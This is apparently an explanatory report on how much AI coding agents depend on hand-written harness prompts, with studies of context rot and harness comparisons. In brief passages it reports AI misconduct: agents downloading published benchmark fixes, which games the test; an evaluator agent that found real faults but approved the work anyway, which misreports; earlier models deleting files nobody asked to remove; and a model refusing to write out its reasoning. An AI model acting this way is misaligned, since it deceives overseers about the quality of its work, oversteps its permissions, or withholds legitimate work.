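# How much AI agents still depend on hand-written scaffolding prompts, and what autonomous long-context inference would require

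## Agents, harnesses and the trouble with long inputs

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, together with software, called the harness, that carries out the model's actions. The harness runs the steps in order, supplies tools, and selects the text the model receives at each step. It also contains scaffolding prompts, which are instructions that people write in advance about how to work, such as which steps to follow, when to summarise and what to check before finishing. These are separate from the user's request. Early agents could do very little without scaffolding prompts. How much the best models of late 2026 still need them is an open question, especially when the input is far longer than a model can process at once.

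### From one call to an agent

A language model takes in text and continues it, and each such exchange is known as a call. Developers measure the text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call, input and output combined. Nothing carries over from one call to the next unless it is included in the next input.

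*Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) puts the first Harry Potter book at about 100,000 tokens, the US tax code at roughly 3 million and the Linux kernel's source code at about 300 million. In 2019, GPT-2 had a context window of 1,024 tokens. The model that led Artificial Analysis' ranking in November 2026 has a window of one million, according to the tester's profile, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. A leading model can therefore take in about ten novels of that length in one call, but not the whole tax code.

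The user's question may be a single line of what fills that window. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* lists the rest: standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, data from outside, and the history of messages so far. The same article defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model). The loop runs like this:

1. The harness puts together an input from the scaffolding prompt, the tool descriptions, the user's task and the history.
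2. It calls the model, which returns some text, usually with a request for an action: open this file, run this test, search for this phrase.
3. If the text declares the task finished, the loop ends and the user gets the answer.
4. Otherwise the harness performs the action and adds both the request and its result to the history.
5. It goes back to the beginning with the longer history, which it shortens first if the window is full.

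### The parts of a harness

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents. It defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which is everything except the model. ("Scaffold" means nearly the same as "harness".) It counts seven subsystems in the harness, including safety controls and connections to other agents, but the scaffolding prompts, the code that controls the agent's loop, and the tools do most to guide the model.

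Mini-SWE-Agent, the smallest system they examined, has all three in about 100 lines: one prompt template, control code that is a simple loop with limits on cost and number of steps, and a single tool that runs terminal commands. Anthropic's Claude Code, near the other end of the range, has 43 tools, a permission system and ways to launch more agents.

Guidance can move between these parts, which makes it easy to misjudge how independent a model has become. Suppose a prompt tells an agent to summarise its history once the history passes 150,000 tokens. A developer might delete that sentence for any of three reasons: the model does just as well without it, a programmer has written the rule into the harness's control code, or training has taught the model to summarise at sensible moments unprompted. The prompt looks the same in all three cases, but in the second the agent depends on a human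 rule as much as before.

A model can also get guidance from its tools. In its June 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported that earlier Claude models struggled with the video game Pokémon FireRed even when a harness gave them extra help. Fable 5 finished the game from raw screenshots, without maps or navigation aids. It needed less scaffolding, but Anthropic presents this as a gain in vision, so it is weak evidence about managing long histories.

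### From ReAct to "harness engineering"

The agent loop began only as a prompting method, as McAteer (2026) points out in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*. Early models answered hard questions better when the prompt told them to reason step by step. ReAct, a technique from October 2022, combined this reasoning with action. The model writes down its reasoning, names an action, reads the result and repeats. Most current agents are still built on this loop, according to Barbaste and colleagues.

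CodeAct kept the loop but had the model write program code, which the harness runs, instead of choosing from a fixed menu of tools. This matters for long inputs. An agent with a simple file-reading tool may make 500 requests to look through 500 files, and every result is added to its history. A few lines of code can search all 500 and print only the matches.

In spring 2023 AutoGPT and BabyAGI had models run the whole loop, but the models could not sustain it. McAteer calculates that if each step succeeds 95% of the time, a twenty-step task succeeds about 36% of the time. This assumes that steps fail independently and that nothing catches errors. OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, followed in late 2024. In February 2025 Claude Code gave the model a terminal and access to files, and permission rules replaced human approval of every change. Barbaste and colleagues trace the phrase "harness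 engineering" to February 2026, when the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto used it in passing and Trivedy, writing for the software company LangChain, then defined it.

Sandlund notes that much early prompt-writing became unnecessary once developers trained models to follow instructions and then taught them to reason through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards attempts that score well. It may be harder to train away the need for guidance about long inputs because, according to Sandlund, ordinary training gives a model little practice in dividing up a document too long to read at once.

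### Why long work goes wrong

The loop adds to the history at every step and removes nothing. Suppose each step adds 5,000 tokens, about the size of a modest file or a test log. After 200 steps, the history fills a million-token window, and the model has processed about 100 million tokens in total because every call reprocesses the whole history. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces earlier history with a summary. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT-6 Astra* that each compaction can drop details such as why an earlier fix failed.

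A larger context window postpones the problem but requires more computation. In the transformer, the design behind current language models, every token can attend to every other, so n tokens form n² pairs, and doubling the input quadruples the number of pairs. Newer designs reduce this growth in computation. Epoch AI, a research group, measured how long models took to begin answering. The delay grew almost in proportion to input length for Claude models, and faster than that for GPT models.

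A model's accuracy also falls as its input grows, well before the context window is full, an effect called context rot. In *Context Rot*, a 2025 report from the company Chroma, Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found them less reliable on longer inputs even in simple tasks. Anthropic suggests this happens because the model's attention has more pairs of tokens to cover and because training data contain more short texts than long ones.

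Those results are out of date for the simple task of finding something in a long text. In OpenAI's MRCR test, a model must find a particular one of eight similar items hidden in a long conversation. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% on inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens, compared with 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Sandlund, writing in October 2026, tested GPT-5.4 on two benchmarks by giving it whole documents of increasing length. RULER consists mostly of searches for planted facts. OOLONG-synth contains counting and other questions whose answers depend on entries throughout the document.

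| Document length (tokens) | RULER | OOLONG-synth |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.954 | 0.718 |
| 20,000 | 0.938 | 0.666 |
| 40,000 | 0.954 | 0.600 |
| 80,000 | 0.954 | 0.539 |
| 160,000 | 0.929 | 0.556 |
| 320,000 | 0.954 | 0.479 |

GPT-5.4 shows no context rot on one benchmark but loses a third of its score on the other at the same lengths, with more than two thirds of its million-token window still empty. Sandlund used only thirty OOLONG-synth questions at each length, so the small rise at 160,000 tokens means little, but the overall fall is large. GPT-5.4 is no longer a leading model, but a stronger one, Claude Mythos 5, shows a similar split on GraphWalks, a test that supplies a network as a long list of links. According to the website Agentpedia's summary of Anthropic's system card, Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens when it had to find the direct parents of a point in the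 network. When it had to trace the network outwards from a point, its score fell from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at a million.

Length by itself may do little harm. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), researchers padded a set of puzzles with other, unsolved puzzles until the input grew from about 99,000 tokens to 790,000. GPT-5.5's score fell from 44.2% to 42.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The content of the extra text seems to matter more. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), neutral filler barely affected four of five small models, while a single statement that contradicted the evidence multiplied the loss of accuracy by between 9 and 110. Those models had at most 3 billion parameters, and most of the tests were short, so the exact figures may not carry over to large models. But *Understanding Axes of Difficulty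 For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), which tested larger models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, also suggests that content matters more. Its tasks hide a target sequence in a long list of words, among decoys that closely resemble it. Accuracy collapsed when the decoys were scattered through the list, although the same decoys did no harm when clustered near the target.

### Difficulty depends on the task

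Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2026), in *Recursive Language Models*, argue that the usable size of a context window depends on the task. They sort tasks by how the work grows with the length of the input, and three of their tests show the range. In S-NIAH (single needle in a haystack), the model has to find one phrase or number hidden in unrelated text. In the version of OOLONG they use, the model gets a long list of questions and has to work out something that depends on nearly every entry, such as how many of the questions are about a place. The list does not state the categories, so the model has to classify each entry and then combine the results. OOLONG-Pairs uses the same list, but the answer depends on pairs of entries, so the model has to compare nearly every entry with every other.

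| Task | What the answer depends on | Work for 1,000 entries | Work for 2,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-NIAH (constant) | one fact | 1 fact to find | 1 fact to find |
| OOLONG (linear) | every entry | 1,000 judgements | 2,000 judgements |
| OOLONG-Pairs (quadratic) | every pair of entries | 499,500 comparisons | 1,999,000 comparisons |

GPT-5, a 2025 model, handled S-NIAH well at every length that fit in its context window. It scored 44.0 out of 100 on OOLONG at 131,000 tokens and 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs at only 32,000. Current models would presumably do better, but one would expect this ordering from the amount of work each task requires.

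Part of the fall in OOLONG scores has more to do with how counts are scored than with attention. A count that is off by one earns 0.75 of a point, and a count that is off by five earns 0.24. A model that misjudges a steady 1% of entries will tend to miss by more as the list grows, so its score will fall even if it handles the last entry as well as the first. Padding adds tokens without adding work, which probably explains why it lowers scores so little.

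Long chains of reasoning are a separate difficulty. In *GraphNIAH*, Tran and Saparov (2026) gave eight models descriptions of scientific papers with their reference lists and asked whether one paper connects to another through a chain of citations. The input contained all the necessary facts. With chains of 16 or 32 papers, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models did no better than chance and mostly answered no. When asked how many papers a given paper connects to, four of the eight models got every question wrong. Tran and Saparov conclude that the models often stop searching too soon. Higher reasoning effort did not reliably help.

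Something similar happens to agents with histories they have built up themselves. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) examined search agents running on GLM, MiniMax and Qwen models with windows of 200,000 tokens or more. As the history lengthened, the agents increasingly gave up or offered uncertain wrong answers, long before the window was full. These inconclusive failures became more common as the history grew even among questions of similar difficulty. That comparison matters because hard questions also produce long histories, which could otherwise explain the pattern without any context rot.

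These problems do not rule out success on long agent runs. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden tests in ProgramBench, where an agent rebuilds a program from its compiled file and its documentation. The runs used the Mini-SWE-Agent harness, and some reached the full million tokens. The score is an average over runs of every length, so it does not isolate the effect of length.

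### The decisions that someone has to make

Any long task raises the questions below. A person can answer them beforehand, in a prompt or in code, or leave the model to answer them during the run. An agent depends on hand-written scaffolding to the extent that it performs worse when the model answers them than when a person does.

- How should the work be split? Ten calls can each count 100 entries of a list, and a line of code can add the results. The same split fails for comparisons between pairs: ten separate batches of 100 contain only 49,500 of the 499,500 pairs, so about nine comparisons in ten fall between batches.
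- What should stay in the input? An agent repairing a program can probably drop an old list of files. It may badly need the reason an earlier repair failed, and as Anthropic warns, the importance of a detail sometimes appears only later.
- When should the model delegate? It can launch a sub-call, a fresh call that works on one piece. Anthropic describes helpers that go through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. The main history stays short, but anything missing from the summary is lost to it. Recursive language models, which keep the long input in a program variable and let the model write code that makes the sub-calls, leave much of this choice to the model.
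- When should it check its work? Take the agent that succeeds at 95% of its steps. If checks caught and repaired half of its errors, its chance of completing twenty steps would rise from 36% to about 60%. Each check costs further calls, and on a long input a thorough one may mean reading everything again.
- When should it stop? A limit on cost or steps, like Mini-SWE-Agent's, ends a run that would otherwise go on forever, but it is no guide to whether the answer is right. A model that decides for itself may quit with half the material unread, or go on searching for something that is not there.

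## What hand-written prompts tell an agent, and what has been deleted

Developers have usually settled these matters in advance. When they see an agent fail, they add a line to the prompt and leave it there. Prithvi Rajasekaran writes in Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) that each part of a harness is based on an assumption that the model cannot do something by itself, and that this assumption may no longer hold when a better model arrives.

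### The failures behind the instructions

Most of the examples below come from Anthropic's guides and engineering articles.

| Kind of text | Example | Failure behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning instructions | think out loud before acting | The model acted without working the problem through |
| Fixed workflows | build one feature at a time | It lost the thread of a long job |
| Rules and prohibitions | never run destructive commands unasked | It deleted files or made changes nobody wanted |
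| Worked examples | sample calls for a tool | It misjudged how to use the tool |
| Repeated reminders | the same instruction in two places | It overlooked instructions far back in the input |
| Verification orders | double-check your work | It declared work finished without checking |
| Planning and progress files | read the progress file and test list first | A fresh session did not know what earlier ones had done |

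The progress files suited agents whose work didn't fit in one context window. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, Anthropic advised developers to explicitly tell the agent to start a new session by reviewing the progress notes, the list of tests and the record of past changes, then running a basic test before building anything new.

Reasoning instructions show most clearly how training can replace a prompt. Martin (2026), writing for Anthropic, explains in *Unhobbling agent harnesses* that before Claude had built-in thinking, it could reason only in its visible output. Developers therefore wrote prompts telling it to think out loud or to brainstorm inside marked tags. Some later added a "think" tool, which let the model reason between actions. Claude could do this natively from the Claude 4 models onwards, so the tool became unnecessary in most cases.

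OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.1 still contained the line "You MUST plan extensively before each function call", which The Decoder quoted in *OpenAI publishes prompting guide for GPT-5.1*. The line was meant to make the model reason carefully even when its built-in reasoning was switched off. With Claude Opus 5.5, Martin warns, asking the model to write out its reasoning may lead it to refuse. But Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* still includes a sample instruction asking Claude to reflect on the result of each tool call before continuing.

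### Claude Code's shrinking prompt

Claude Code is the best example of prompt text being deleted. Its system prompt, the text that the harness sends with every request, first shrank modestly, from 188 lines to 169 in version 2.0 (September 2025), according to the line-by-line comparison in *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes*. "You MUST answer concisely with fewer than 4 lines" became "A concise response is generally less than 4 lines", and a flat ban on unrequested comments in code disappeared. But the rules for git, a program that records versions of code, grew from one prohibition into a list covering destructive commands, skipped checks and forced overwrites of the main branch. The comparison speculates that training had made the deleted lines redundant and that real accidents had prompted the new ones.

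The next cut went much further. In July 2026 Thariq Shihipar reported, in Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), that the company had cut more than 80% of the system prompt for newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, with "no measurable loss" in its coding tests. The rule about comments shows what kind of change this was:

| | Old rule | New rule |
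|---|---|---|
| Wording | "default to writing no comments" | "match its comment density, naming, and idiom" |
| What it asks for where existing code has few comments | few comments | few comments |
| What it asks for where existing code documents every function at length | few comments, one short line at most | full documentation for each new function |

The two rules give the same result for the first kind of code but differ on the second. A person used to set the number of comments without having seen the code; now the model decides, though the prompt still specifies which evidence to use. Version 2.0 had already dropped one ban on comments, so the old rule in this table was probably a milder ban that came back later, which would mean that deleted rules can return.

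Contradictions between instructions were another reason to cut prompts. Anthropic read records of its own staff's sessions and found single requests with conflicting instructions from different sources, one to leave documentation as appropriate and another not to add comments. Claude usually worked out what the user wanted, but it had to think through the conflict first.

In Willison's interview *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026), Shihipar and a colleague, Cat Wu, explained more of the reasoning. Wu said that some instructions were right 90% of the time and misled the model the other 10%, yet Claude received them with every request. One told Claude to always verify changes to a program's user interface, which makes little sense when the user only wants a phrase reworded. The team changed it to advise running the program after larger changes, but Wu doubted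 the new wording too, because it doesn't say what counts as large.

Anthropic deleted worked examples from its prompts because newer models did better without them. Shihipar says that models of the Opus 4 generation needed many examples, but later ones were more inventive than the examples they received. Anthropic now puts some of that guidance into the design of its tools. For instance, a model can partly infer how to use a to-do list tool from the only states it accepts, "pending", "in_progress" and "completed".

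### What the 80% leaves open

Anthropic moved some of the system prompt's text elsewhere instead of deleting it. Instructions for code review and verification went into skills, which are short guides that the agent opens when a task calls for them. Instructions on using tools went into the tools' own descriptions, some of which the agent can look up only when it needs them. If a 10,000-token prompt shrank to 2,000 tokens and 3,000 of the removed tokens moved elsewhere, the system prompt would be 80% shorter, but the harness would still hold half the original hand-written guidance. Anthropic has not said how much of the text it actually removed was moved and how much was deleted.

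Moving prompt text elsewhere, rather than deleting it, can still give the model a decision to make. For example, a person writes the verification guide in a skill, but the model decides when to read it. Memory now depends even less on hand-written text. Users once saved notes by hand to a project file called CLAUDE.md, but Claude now chooses what to save and writes the notes itself.

The phrase "no measurable loss" also depends on what the team measured. Wu told Willison that the team optimises first for tasks where Claude gets a complete description and the full codebase, and that it is not fully confident in its tests of prompt changes. Other faults, such as stopping after two parts of a five-part job to ask whether to continue, need separate behavioural tests, which the team was still building. Dickson (2026) reports in *A coding agent’s harness can triple its cost* that the choice of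 harness can triple an agent's cost without a measurable gain in accuracy, so coding benchmarks may be too coarse to detect the effects of prompt changes. They are also weak evidence about tasks like OOLONG, where the answer depends on entries throughout a long document.

The cut applies only to Anthropic's strongest models. Wu said older models still receive the full prompt because they lack the judgement that the short version relies on. Many users also add their own guidance. Zaninotto (2026) examined 246 public code repositories in *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026* and listed two harness collections with 288,000 and 260,000 stars, which users give to bookmark projects they like. Stars show users' interest in a project but don't measure whether its guidance helps.

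### What an extra check costs

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* tells developers to delete instructions to verify work, because the model already checks its own work and the added instructions make it check too much. In December 2026, Martin measured the cost of added checks on 44 customer-support tickets, which the article calls a toy benchmark. In one test, Claude Opus 5.5 was told to look up an order again after any refund or escalation, which raised the average cost per ticket from 1.59 to 1.95 cents, or 23%. In another, a second model reviewed every tool call before the harness carried it out, which raised the cost from 1.81 to 3.42 cents, or 89%. Neither check improved the results.

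The extra costs are clear, but 44 tickets are too few to tell us much about rare mistakes. If an agent mishandled one ticket in a hundred, there would be a 64% chance that none of the 44 was mishandled, leaving even a perfect check with nothing to catch. Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on how much a mistake costs. If each check prevented one wrong refund per 1,000 tickets, the repeated lookup would cost $3.60 per wrong refund prevented and the reviewer $16.10. Either might be too expensive for a shop that sells socks, but a laptop shop would probably pay for at least one of them.

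### From ten sprints to one final check

Rajasekaran removed guidance in stages from a harness for building whole applications as the models changed. An earlier Anthropic harness ran on Sonnet 4.5, which rushed to finish when, by its own estimate, it was nearing the end of its context window, a behavior Anthropic called "context anxiety". Compaction did not fix this, so the harness cleared the window and started a fresh agent with a handover file. Opus 4.5 largely did not rush in this way, so Rajasekaran dropped the resets and let one session run with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses this as its example of an assumption that became outdated.

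The new harness still gave Opus 4.5 a great deal of structure. Three agents shared the work:

1. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification.
2. A generator built the application one feature at a time, in stages called sprints.
3. An evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would and graded each sprint. If any score fell below a fixed threshold, the sprint failed and the generator received detailed feedback.

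Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator also agreed on what would count as finished.

Rajasekaran gave this harness and a single agent the same one-sentence request for a program for making retro video games. The harness's planner turned the sentence into 16 features over ten sprints, and the third sprint had 27 test criteria. The harness cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent. But in the single agent's version, nothing on the screen responded to the player. The harness produced a game that worked, although it had a wall too high to jump, and Rajasekaran got stuck behind it.

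The evaluator needed scaffolding of its own. In early runs it found real faults, then produced reasons to approve the work anyway. Over several rounds, Rajasekaran read its logs for judgements that seemed wrong and rewrote its prompt. According to Anthropic, making a separate evaluator sceptical is much easier than making an agent critical of its own work.

Rajasekaran was already trying to simplify the harness when Opus 4.6 arrived. A radical cut had failed to match the original's results and left it unclear which parts mattered, so Rajasekaran began removing one part at a time. The new version dropped the sprints and moved the evaluator to the end of the run. It kept the planner because without it the generator started building straight away and made an application with fewer features.

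The new version then built a browser-based music production program. The generator worked coherently for more than two hours without sprints, and the whole run took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator still found serious gaps. Users could not drag clips along the timeline, and the record button captured no sound.

The game maker and the music program are different applications, so we can't compare them to learn how much the sprints would have helped Opus 4.6. But the model had taken over one large decision, how to divide the building work. A person still decided that a plan should come first and that a separate agent should judge the result. Rajasekaran found the final check worth its cost only when the model couldn't do the task reliably alone. Martin now points developers to features that build this check into the harness, such as Claude Code's goal command.

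### What the developers of models now advise

OpenAI likewise warned in its GPT-5.5 guide, quoted by gu-log (2026), that old prompts often over-specify the process because earlier models needed more help to stay on track. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal coding runs, while cutting tokens by 41–66% and cost by 33–67%. OpenAI treats these ranges as a rough indication and tells developers to remove one group of instructions at a time and rerun their tests. The result goes further than Anthropic's because it suggests that some of the deleted text had been lowering scores.

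All three large developers are wary of sweeping prohibitions. Google Cloud warns in its Gemini 3 guide that an order such as "do not guess" can make the model fail at basic logic or arithmetic. OpenAI found that repeating "ask first" leads GPT-5.6 to request approval for safe, expected actions. Anthropic recommends in its general guide describing the desired result and giving the reason for a rule so that Claude can generalise from it.

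Google, OpenAI and Anthropic disagree more about examples. Google's *Prompt design strategies* recommends always including a few and suggests that clear ones can replace the instructions. OpenAI would keep examples that express a product requirement or correct a measured weakness. Anthropic removed examples from Claude Code, but its general guide still calls them a reliable way to control format and tone. These positions are compatible, because an example can help set the format of an answer but may narrow the search if it shows how to explore a problem. Google's advice may be partly out of date, since the same page still urges care with "math and logic problems".

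Google is also more willing to prescribe the process. Its general guide suggests dividing complex tasks into a chain of prompts, each using the output of the last. Google has also published an agent template that tells the model to plan before acting. According to the copy in Agentpedia's *Strong Reasoner & Planner Agent (Official Google Template)*, researchers found that the template improves results on benchmarks where an agent must follow a complex rulebook while dealing with a user. Those tasks are quite different from the coding tests behind Anthropic's cut, so both findings could be right. For models with built-in reasoning, Google Cloud's *Thinking prompting guide* is closer to the others and suggests starting with a general description of the outcome, then adding step-by-step instructions only if the first attempt falls short.

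OpenAI and Anthropic now give nearly opposite advice about prompting a model to check its work. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* supplies a prompt telling the model to check that its work fully satisfies the request before it finishes. The prompt is meant mainly to keep the model from stopping early, because it may propose a next step and then wait for confirmation. A few months earlier, *Using GPT-6* offered a prompt to limit testing, because GPT-6 Astra tended to run broader tests than small coding tasks required.

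Prompts about delegation also depend on the model. OpenAI provides a prompt that encourages GPT-6 Astra to hand work to other agents, because it may delegate less than a developer wants. Claude Opus 5 delegates too readily, so Anthropic provides a prompt to restrain it and recommends fixed limits in code on how many agents it can launch. Claude Code's standard system prompt has been cut by more than 80%, but it includes an extra instruction about delegation when Claude Code runs Opus 5.

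## How much the harness changes results

Anthropic cut most of Claude Code's system prompt and found "no measurable loss", but it was testing its own product. Other researchers have kept the model and tasks the same and changed the harness, the software around the model. On coding tasks, this usually changes the score by a few points and often changes the cost by much more. In some pairings of model and harness, though, the score changes enough to reverse a ranking of models.

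### Changing one part at a time

The simplest way to measure what one part of a harness contributes is an ablation, in which researchers run the agent, remove or replace that part, and run it again with the same model on the same tasks. *Beyond the Model* (2026) instead starts with a minimal harness and adds tools, compression, planning, helper agents and skills one by one.

Harnesses need to be compared on the same tasks because success depends much more on the task than on the harness. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compared three models across 642 coding tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%.

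Researchers therefore compare results task by task. Suppose harness A solves 50 of 100 tasks and harness B solves 54. If both solve the same 46 and fail the same 42, their results differ on only 12 tasks, of which A solves four and B solves eight. Twelve fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 39% of the time, so B's lead is very weak evidence that it is better. Studies usually report this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. If the interval includes zero, the data don't establish which harness is better. If it is also wide, they don't establish that the two are equal either.

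An unchanged agent also gives different results from one run to the next. Liu and Han (2026) measured this in *What Does a Harness Buy?* by running seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent) and then repeating runs with nothing changed. Most of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real faults in public Python projects. Liu and Han had to cut off internet access because 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts in early runs had downloaded the published fix. On the 45 hardest tasks, a rerun typically changed 13% of outcomes. Switching harnesses also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%.

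A single run can be misleading. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 easier tasks, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Across both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant. Liu and Han calculate that 445 tasks are enough to detect a real difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. With only 45 tasks, a study would miss a 13-point difference about half the time.

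### Which parts matter, and for which models

In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness with three replaceable parts: planning, tools and context management. They tested three sizes of Nemotron-3 (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters) and Mistral-Medium-3.5 (128 billion) on tasks from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. They ran each model in 22 settings on each benchmark, 176 combinations in all.

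The planning part consists mostly of scaffolding prompts. They tell the model to write a plan before acting, repeat the instruction until a plan exists, and include the current plan in every later input. The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified when the researchers removed planning, and when they replaced the tools for reading, searching and editing files with a plain shell, which runs typed commands. Each cell gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

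| Model | Full harness | Without planning | Shell only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2%, $0.09 | 13.6%, $0.02 | 10.2%, $0.03 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0%, $0.34 | 46.6%, $0.25 | 42.4%, $0.35 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8%, $2.33 | 67.8%, $3.31 | 69.4%, $1.11 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6%, $3.14 | 69.0%, $4.65 | 45.4%, $1.72 |

Planning prompts nearly doubled the smallest model's success rate. The share of its runs that ended before it had edited any file fell from 69% to 28%. The two strongest models solved no more tasks with planning, but their costs fell by about 30%, mostly because they repeated fewer checks after an edit. A developer who counted only solved tasks would have missed this saving of a dollar or more per task. With GPT-5.6, however, OpenAI found that leaner prompts lowered costs, so the effect on cost probably depends on which instructions a developer removes.

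The largest Nemotron model did better with only a shell, at half the cost, because it could combine several operations in one command. The smallest Nemotron kept calling tools that had been removed, which ended two thirds of its shell-only runs on Terminal-Bench. With the file tools, Mistral solved slightly more SWE-bench tasks than the largest Nemotron, but its score fell 23 points without them, so a generally strong model is not necessarily good with a shell. On Terminal-Bench, where Mistral already did most of its work through the shell, it scored about 7 points higher without the file tools.

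Context management mattered most when the window was small. With a 32,000-token window, agents that shortened their history solved a share of SWE-bench tasks 35.7 percentage points higher than agents that did not. The gap fell to 15.9 points at 64,000 tokens, 5.5 at 96,000 and 2.7 at 128,000. Most of the benefit came from preventing runs from ending because they overflowed the window. Without any management, 79% of runs overflowed at 32,000 tokens, but only 9% did at 128,000. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) found a similar benefit with a 20,480-token window. A harness that shortened old tool results and intervened when work stalled raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169.

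Fan and colleagues also let models retrieve tool results that the harness had removed. In 36 of the 64 settings that offered this option, no model used it, and the option didn't improve accuracy.

These results come from one planning prompt, with only one run per task in each setting. None of the four models was among the leaders of late 2026. The study is good evidence that the same instruction can affect models differently, but weaker evidence of how it would affect a leading model.

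### Swapping the whole harness

Most studies replace the entire harness, which is closer to the choice users face. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Switching harnesses changed the share of tasks each model solved by 0 to 8 percentage points. Even the 8-point gap could be due to chance, since its uncertainty interval just reached zero. All three harnesses had nearly the same system prompt, so any real differences come mainly from tools and control code.

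*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested the common assumption among users that a model works best in the harness its own company designed for it. The test used 80 tasks that were not public before the models' training ended. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's harness and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's, and both also ran in deepagents, which works with models from many companies.

| Model | Own company's harness | deepagents | Difference | 95% interval |
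|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% | -1.25 points | -10.0 to +7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 points | -4.4 to +6.9 |

Neither matched pair shows an advantage, but the intervals are too wide to rule one out. Anthropic's harness could be from 10 points worse than deepagents to 7.5 points better. Arjmandi also deliberately included all 24 tasks on which the two matched pairs had disagreed in a trial run, so the tasks were not a random sample.

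Claude's average also combines two opposite results. Claude scored 9.0 points lower in Anthropic's harness than in deepagents on 61 tasks taken from real code repositories, but 23.7 points higher on 19 programming-contest problems. These differences nearly cancel in the average because there were more repository tasks. If contest problems had made up half of the tasks instead of a quarter, Claude would have scored about 7 points higher overall in Anthropic's harness. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, and there were only 19 contest problems, so the pattern needs a new test. The GPT-5.5 results can't help confirm it because that model solved every contest problem in both harnesses.

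*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of five models and four harnesses on three benchmarks. It also tested Claude in Claude Code and GPT in OpenAI's Codex, for a total of 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. The table shows the share of 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 that each of three models solved.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
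|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% | 17.5% |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% | 11.1% |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | 28.6% |
| The model company's own | 49.2% | 55.6% | not tested |

Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-6 Astra by 8 points in OpenHands but lost to it by 30 in PI, a very lean harness. Of the companies' own harnesses, Claude Code gave Claude its highest scores on the other two benchmarks, but Codex never gave GPT its highest score.

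Li and colleagues counted only one run per task, so some of the difference between harnesses is noise. If a rerun changed 13% of outcomes, as in Liu and Han's tests, about 8 of the 63 tasks would flip between solved and unsolved, and some of those flips would cancel out. Claude solved 17 more tasks in OpenHands than in PI, which is hard to attribute to chance. Chance could much more easily explain GPT-6 Astra's range of 31 to 38 tasks.

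Kimi K3 did best in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks, but this result calls for caution. Li and colleagues assembled the openJiuwen agent themselves from the framework's parts, including a component that, on two of the benchmarks, showed the model how much time remained. Also, errors from the model's provider cut short 25 of Kimi's 62 Terminal-Bench runs in PI, and all 25 count as failures.

Liu and Han found similar reversals, and reruns supported them. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than both other harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set of tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, it scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent over two runs.

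### Similar scores, different bills

Of the three harnesses Vats and Golev tested, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, though the two took similar numbers of turns. OpenCode used 1.15 million tokens per solved task with Qwen and 1.55 million with MiniMax, while Goose used 28,000 and 37,000.

However, Goose's token counts look too low to compare with OpenCode's. With Qwen, Goose solved 48% of the tasks, so 28,000 tokens per solved task means about 13,500 per attempted task. Goose averaged 18 turns per task, which leaves only 750 tokens per turn. The instructions and history resent with each call should alone exceed that. Goose's total probably leaves out much of this resent text, which OpenCode's total includes. Vats and Golev think accounting differences are probably one cause of the gap, though they consider the 40-fold ratio sound.

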